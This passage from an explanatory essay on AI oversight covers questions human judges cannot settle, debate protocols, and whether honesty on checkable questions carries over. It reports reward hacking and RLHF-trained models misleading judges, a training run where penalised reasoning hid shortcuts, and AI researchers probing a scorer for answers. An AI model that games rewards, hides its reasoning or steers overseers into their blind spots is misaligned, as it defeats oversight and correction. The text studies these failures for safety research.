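The other 540 questions contribute nothing, because c(x) is 0 there. If the predictor is multicalibrated for C with a tolerance below 0.045, C cannot contain this rule. Ordinary multiaccuracy also excludes the rule if its tolerance is below 0.027, the same total divided by all 1,000 questions.

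A rule might still pick out the exceptions roughly. Let it select a share s of the group, and let r be the share of noes among the questions it selects. The test's value is then −s(r − 0.05), so a tolerance of ε implies

r ≤ 0.05 + ε/s.

For a selection of 60 questions, s is 0.1. With ε = 0.001, at most 6% of them can be noes, which is between three and four questions. A random draw would contain three on average. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 15%, or nine questions. A rule that selects only six questions, all of them exceptions, has a test value of −0.0095, so it also passes at ε = 0.01. With a loose tolerance, an overseer could therefore still find some exceptions by looking.

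At a strict tolerance, aiming checks within the group is hardly better than drawing at random. The overseer can estimate the number of mistakes in the group from a small random sample, and fewer than 60 random draws, each settled by the specialist, give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But finding nearly all 30 mistakes means settling nearly all 600 questions.

The bound covers only rules in C. A person with other skills, or the AI system under review, may see a difference, as the radiologists did among X-rays that eight algorithms had classified alike.

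### Answers for fitting the predictor

Fitting a predictor requires questions with known answers, and is manageable where those exist. Casacuberta and colleagues (2026) note that common machine-learning models trained to minimise a standard measure of error already achieve some form of multiaccuracy, and that standard software can then calibrate them. Full multicalibration has less software support and has needed considerably more data in experiments.

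If the search for failed tests reliably finds a pattern only when some rule in C has a correlation of at least α with the answers, the tolerance also cannot in general go below α/2. Excluding the discrepancy of 0.027 therefore requires a search that can detect correlations of about 0.05.

The questions that overseers find hardest, such as the fuzzy research tasks described earlier, have no answer key. An obvious substitute is the overseer's own verdicts. In the running example, the overseer says yes to every question, so a predictor fitted to those verdicts would give every question probability 1. Measured against the verdicts, it would be perfectly calibrated and pass every test, and the formula for the region would give a weight of zero.

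A different problem arises if specialists have settled only questions like the 600. A predictor that gives 0.95 to everything passes every test on those questions, and so does one that gives 0.95 to the 600 and 0.5 to the rest. Only the second reveals the visible part of the region, but the known answers give no reason to prefer it.

### Questions that the debaters choose

In a spot check, the overseer draws questions at random, so the region turns up in proportion to its density. In a debate, a person judges only the small claim that the debaters' moves lead to. Across debates, anywhere from none to all of these claims could lie in the region.

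Most theorems on debate do not address this problem. Li and colleagues represent the person as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any query, and note that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same. Debate then establishes what the person's judgements imply, so the result can be wrong if those judgements are wrong.

The exception is the May 2025 proposal by Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, described earlier. It allows for a person who is wrong on an unknown set of questions, up to a share ε of the total. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may choose a set of questions no larger than that share and overrule the person's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice needs an argument that holds whichever of these answers Bob changes.

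Bob's set is too large to write down. Irving proposed saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether each question is marked, restoring the saved state every time so that it cannot adapt its answers. The overseer can check that the copy does not mark too many questions by sampling questions and counting the marks, without knowing the true answers. However, the copy would have to think through a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid that.

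The share ε is defined only relative to a distribution of questions. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the one that trained debaters produce by how they play. Even if a person is rarely wrong on natural questions, debaters might steer towards strange ones that fall mostly within the small share the person gets wrong.

Suppose a person is wrong on a fraction ε of questions drawn from the natural distribution. If no question is more than k times as common in debates as in that distribution, the person's error rate in debates is at most kε. For someone who is wrong on 1% of natural questions, this limit is 10% when k is 10. When k is 100, the limit is 100%, so every debate could end on a question the person gets wrong.

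A person who errs on 1% of questions can have a hardcore region covering up to 2% of them. If debates end at random points in that region, the person does no better than guessing. But a debater who knows the true answers there could steer debates to end only on the half that the person gets wrong. Judges in C would generally be unable to notice, because telling the two halves apart amounts to knowing the answers.

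Irving remarked that if the debaters are limited to small circuits, the protocol can take account only of sets of questions that have an efficient description. In the running example, a Bob who had the predictor could mark the 400 visible questions, if ε allowed that many. A Bob limited to rules in C could not mark the 30 exceptions without also marking many ordinary questions. A dishonest debater of the same strength would also struggle to recognise the exceptions and lead the person to them. This protection is incomplete because producing a hard question can be easier than recognising one. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and then know the factors of a number that nobody else can factor.

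### How large the share of errors is

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, objected in a comment that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving's first suggestion, to pay for more careful answers, helps only if we know which distribution to sample from.

Comparing a person's answers with the careful ones would take few questions. If the person agrees with the careful answers on all 300 questions in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that they would disagree on no more than 1% of the distribution the sample came from. But the comparison counts only the mistakes that extra care corrects. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and careful teams repeat four fifths of those mistakes, the measured rate is about 1%.

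Irving also suggested setting ε by what the protocol can tolerate. He conceded that this is not a very good option, but expected that developers will have to set a number of safety parameters that way.

Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's marks. Suppose a device that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually halt replaces the person, and the claim is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can mark every one of them. With a million equally likely questions and ε = 1%, Bob may mark 10,000, so an argument that relies on ten questions will not survive. Alice can then win only if she can settle the claim without the device. The example assumes that Bob chooses his marks after seeing the claim, as he does in Irving's protocol.

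The objection is weaker if we count errors only among the questions that one argument uses. Chen and colleagues do this in their work on robust computations, where Bob could change only one answer in a hundred at ε = 1%. But this assumes more about people, who have to be right on 99% of the questions the computation asks. A low error rate on natural questions does not guarantee that. Rephrasing the questions or asking several people would reduce careless slips, but would not correct a mistake that everyone makes however the question is phrased.

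### What training does to the errors that remain

Even when the overseer picks the questions at random, training can affect where the system's mistakes fall. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a system's answers, a *reward model* learns to imitate their ratings, and training pushes the system towards answers that score well. The system may then get good ratings while doing worse at what the ratings are meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

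Training can make a check less informative without adding new mistakes. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong and an overseer notices 60 of them. Training removes 50 of the mistakes that the overseer notices and none of the others. The overseer now notices only 10 of the remaining 50 mistakes, so the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. Someone who went by the number of rejections would conclude that mistakes had fallen by five-sixths, when they had fallen by half.

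Training could also make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People with relevant experience had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The reading model had two versions, one trained against a reward model built for the task and the other against a reward model built from general preferences between chatbots' answers.

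| Task | Change in approval, in percentage points | Right verdicts before training | Right verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | +6.0 | 57.1% | 41.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 68.7% | 54.3% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Training lowered people's accuracy in judging answers from clearly above chance to nearly chance in two of the three cases, and to below chance in the third. Wen and colleagues also looked separately at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the reward model for the task, people's rate of approving wrong answers to those questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. So the overseers' accuracy did not fall only because easily noticed mistakes disappeared. Any earlier estimate of ε would also be out of date, since the same kind of person judging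 the same kind of question made more mistakes after training.

In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest available tests. People's verdicts correlated more strongly with that reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). After training, the model's programs were harder for people to read and contained fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for.

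### A replication that found the opposite

The experiment has not held up well. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The code cut the reading passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage and scored only the question, the two options and the model's argument.

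Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. Something about the original model or its training must therefore have contributed to the original result, in addition to the missing text.

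The replication covered one of the three cases and did not repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they point out that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

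A version of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check long sources.

The dispute is about what counts as ordinary training, but what the judge could see can explain both results. A reward model without the passage has almost no basis for telling right answers from wrong ones, so nearly every question falls in its hardcore region. Training against it can raise the reward only by changing something other than correctness. A reward model with the passage has a signal, and training against it made the answers more accurate. This reading rests on a single replicated case, in which the language model also changed. If it is right, RLHF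 is most dangerous on tasks where overseers cannot take in the material that would settle the question, even if RLHF works well on reading tests.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, found a mild form of reward hacking in published models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, which nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave. It measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether the models represent their citations as false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can tilt a reward model towards agreeing with the user and how that tilt carries over into the trained system's behaviour. Such a tilt pushes a system towards echoing its overseer, which in the running example raises acceptance from 770 answers to all 1,000.

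### A penalty on written reasoning

Modern language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read both. The reasoning is useful when the answer alone carries no signal, because a model taking a shortcut often mentions it. Google found that training can make the reasoning less informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run penalised shortcuts, and the penalty applied to the written reasoning as well as the final work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

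These figures measure different things, but we can combine them roughly. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the features, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the run by how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while shortcuts became more common.

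Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall. This is one pair of runs, and the size of the effect may differ between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so a penalty might have less effect on OpenAI's models.

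An overseer can avoid this effect by keeping the written reasoning out of training. The overseer can still use the reasoning to count shortcuts, but needs another signal to train the model not to take them.

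## Whether good answers on checkable questions carry over to the rest

Many overseers train and test a system on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that if it is truthful there, it will be truthful everywhere. People make the same inference when they believe a system on unfamiliar subjects because they found it reliable on familiar ones. If the inference were sound, an overseer would not need any signal inside the hardcore region.

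### What the theorems leave open

In the running example, suppose a specialist settles all 540 questions outside the region. One system answers all 1,000 questions correctly. A second has the same knowledge but gives the opposite of the true answer to each of the 460 questions in the region. Both get 540 out of 540 on the specialist's questions.

The hardcore lemma limits only judges in C, so it allows a system that answers every question well as well as one that answers only the checked questions well. The theorems therefore neither support nor refute the inference from good answers on checked questions to good answers on unchecked ones.

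Passing the specialist's check rules out systems that make mistakes on the 540 questions. But both systems were certain to pass, so the result does not change the odds between them. If a training method produces the first system nine times as often as the second, the odds are nine to one both before and after the check. Any inference about the remaining questions has to depend on what kind of system the training tends to produce.

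More unlabelled data does not help either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student model that learns from weaker supervisors. In their example, u, z and v are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and the student can represent only u and z. A supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the student does worse than its supervisor, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. If the truth is −(u/2 + v), the student does better, with 8.25 against 11.25. The inputs and labels are identical in both cases.

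Li and Cai show that a modest number of true answers can be enough to determine whether good answers on checkable questions carry over to the rest. These answers may be noisy, as long as the noise averages to zero on each kind of input. The overseer's own verdicts in the hardcore region do not meet this condition, because they are yes whatever the true answer.

### Two simple rules that fit the checked answers

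Paul Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) explains why good answers on checkable questions might or might not carry over to the rest. Suppose developers train an AI to make money and to answer questions, but train its answers only on questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the developers want it to tell them about the merger. They hope that "answer honestly" is a natural rule for the AI to learn, and that it will keep following the rule when they ask about things nobody can check.

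The argument for expecting good answers to carry over is that training tends to find simple rules. A system that is truthful only on checked questions needs everything a fully truthful system needs, plus a way to recognise the checked questions and a way to answer the rest. Suppose that each extra yes-or-no choice needed to describe a rule halves the chance that training finds it. If the exception takes 20 such choices to describe, the rule with the exception is about a million times less likely than the rule without it. Nobody has shown that training neural networks penalises complexity this precisely, but simplicity does count against the system that is truthful only on checked questions.

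The simplicity argument is weaker against a rule that Christiano considered a more serious rival, which is to predict what a person would answer. This rule needs no exception, because it gives the true answer where people are reliable and their guess where they are guessing. Honesty is simpler only if the system can translate its own knowledge into human language more easily than it can model the people who ask the questions.

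A summary in the comments on Christiano's post gives reasons why training might produce a system that predicts people's answers instead of an honest one. If people get 20 of 1,000 training answers wrong, an honest system fails to match those 20, but a system that predicts people can match all 1,000. The AI may also need a model of people for its main task, and can then reuse it to answer questions. Or the AI may learn to answer from what a person could observe and ignore its other information. An earlier experiment in training from human feedback produced a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object.

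The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) is about this problem. A model predicts what a camera will show, and its internal state may contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera. *ELK prize results* describes a case with two possible worlds. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. An honest system gives different answers in the two worlds, but a system that predicts human answers gives the same one, because a person would see the same picture in both. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since stated the problem formally, using diagrams of how decisions and hidden facts affect one another.

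*ELK prize results* describes a strategy of rewarding a system whose answers depend on what is actually happening in the two worlds. This would count against a system that predicts what people would say. But a system that always reports the reverse of the truth gives answers that depend just as much on what is happening, so the overseer would still need other evidence that the answers are not reversed.

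### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experiments can show which rule training finds in particular cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on true answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on true answers.

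Their measure is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on true answers. If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 84%, then PGR is 12/24, or 0.5. PGR is 0 for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling.

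The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student typically recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

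This is some evidence against the rival rule, because larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. But Burns and colleagues warn that these students had little training in predicting small models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting people, which may make it easier for them to imitate the overseer. The students had also already been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, which may have made some of the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

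Later work on *easy-to-hard generalisation* trains a model on good labels for easy questions, rather than poor labels for hard ones, and tests it on hard questions. Peter Hase and colleagues titled their 2024 paper on this approach *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. For one method, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

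The same study shows how the carry-over can fail. The researchers gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one, chosen at random. Most of the methods, including some that use no labels, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation instead usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. An overseer without the true answers would see no sign of these failures.

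The gains from weak supervision can also disappear when the kind of question changes. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that a student trained with the basic method often does worse than its supervisors when the test questions differ from the training questions. Moving from checkable to uncheckable questions is a change of this kind.

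### The strongest recent results

The best results come from choosing which weak labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer was right. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, applied it to different sets, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right.

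They measure recovery relative to the student's score before training, which is stricter than PGR. The table shows one case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model supervised a 13-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions. The PGR column applies Burns and colleagues' formula to the published scores.

| Student | Accuracy | Recovery from the untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, for comparison | 43.1% | | 0 |
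| Before training | 73.8% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Trained on true answers | 81.2% | 100% | 1 |

A PGR of 0.81 before any training means that the student could already close most of the gap, so a high PGR can be weak evidence that the supervision was good. Across all eight model pairs on these questions, filtering recovered between 93% and 114% of the gain from true answers. On competition mathematics it recovered between 89% and 93%, even though the weakest supervisor solved only about 4% of the test problems. The filter worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

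*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise PGR on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the team's human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

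The AI researchers could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the true answers. Some found they could work out the true answer to a question by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. The human team tested the methods on fresh datasets to guard against such tricks. But even without tricks, the search for a better method relied on those scores, which an overseer working inside a hardcore region doesn't have.

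### Why these experiments do not reproduce the region

The weak supervisors in these experiments make many mistakes, but they do better than chance. The Anthropic team chose its weak model partly for that reason. In the table, the supervisor scores 43.1%, while guessing would score about 27% on those questions, most of which have four options.

This matters because a student can learn from a weak signal. If the student is undecided only between the true rule and its exact opposite, about 6,800 labels from a supervisor who is right 51% of the time will usually be enough to identify the true rule, as in the earlier spot check. If the supervisor is right exactly half the time, no number of labels is enough.

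Filtering does not get around this. Suppose a filter keeps a share s of the questions in the region, and the supervisor is right on a share r of those it keeps. We can build a judge that follows the supervisor on those questions and gives one fixed answer, yes or no, to all the others. One of the two fixed answers is right at least half the time, so the judge's accuracy on the region is at least

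1/2 + s(r − 1/2).

If C contains this judge, its accuracy cannot exceed 1/2 + γ, and therefore

r ≤ 1/2 + γ/s.

With γ = 0.01, a filter that keeps a tenth of the questions can raise the share of correct labels to at most 60%, and one that keeps half can raise it to at most 52%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter selected labels that were 98% correct on the multiple-choice questions. The weak model and its filter together had a strong signal there, which a hardcore region rules out.

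The experiments also need true answers for scoring. This need not be a flaw, because an experimenter can know the answers as long as the supervisors do not. However, none of the experiments used supervisors who were truly guessing.

### An experiment with supervisors at chance

Christiano proposed most of this experimental design in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). A language model trained on a lot of English and French text should have learned much about what French sentences mean. People who speak no French can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and its answers about word meanings against a dictionary, but they cannot check whether a sentence sounds angry or sad. They train the model only on grammar and definitions, and bilingual speakers then score its answers about tone.

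To reproduce a hardcore region, the experimenters would first have to show that the non-experts are at chance on the held-out questions. With about 2,400 verdicts, they could measure the non-experts' accuracy to within two percentage points. They should also test pooled verdicts, because a majority vote can be right more often than the individual voters. If 101 people are each right 51% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 58% of the time.

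One group of models would then train only on the questions that non-experts can judge. A second would also train on the non-experts' verdicts about the held-out questions, as a system does when people rate everything it produces. An untrained model and one trained on the experts' answers would give the floor and the ceiling. If the held-out questions have yes-or-no answers, the rules that a model might learn lead to different results:

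| Rule the model learned | Right on held-out questions | Agrees with the non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | Near the ceiling | About 50% |
| Predict the non-experts' answers | About 50% | Near 100% |
| Guess | About 50% | About 50% |

The second group of models can learn to predict the non-experts' verdicts only if those verdicts follow a pattern, such as preferring confident answers, rather than being random.

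Christiano put the chance of a strongly positive result at perhaps 50%, and expected better results if people also rewarded answers that were plausible and consistent with one another. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%, and warned that rewarding plausibility tends to produce answers that are plausible but wrong. The commenter added that a negative result would count against relying on carry-over, but not against methods such as debate, which try to improve the supervision.

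Some experiments come close to this design. Canavan and colleagues trained a number-comparison probe without labels on the hard questions, then scored it against the true answers. This resembles the group that trains only on checkable questions, except that people can also answer the hard questions, and nobody rewarded the model for pleasing a judge. The disputed RLHF experiment on shortened reading passages is less similar, because the answering model usually didn't know the answer.

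In *sandwiching* experiments, a non-expert supervises a model with some form of assistance, and an expert judges the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to software, where the users cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check the code. These users may still judge better than chance, and the assistance is meant to improve their judgement. The design therefore tests whether supervision can be improved more than it tests whether good answers on checkable questions carry over to the rest.

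Christiano pointed out that French also has a weakness as a test case. Honest explanations of French sentences are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model may easily answer honestly about French for reasons that would not apply to questions no person can answer. He suggested games instead, such as asking a Go-playing system which groups of stones will survive, provided it had not read human commentary on the game.

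Success in any of these settings would cover only one step on the way from checkable to uncheckable questions. Christiano distinguished four kinds of question: those people can answer quickly, those that need careful thought, those where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and those people never get right. Overseers can train a system on the first kind, score it on the second, and then repeat the test one step further on, but they cannot score the last step because people never get those answers right. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that, for hard-to-supervise tasks in safety research, relying on carry-over requires a way to predict it, because nobody can measure it directly.
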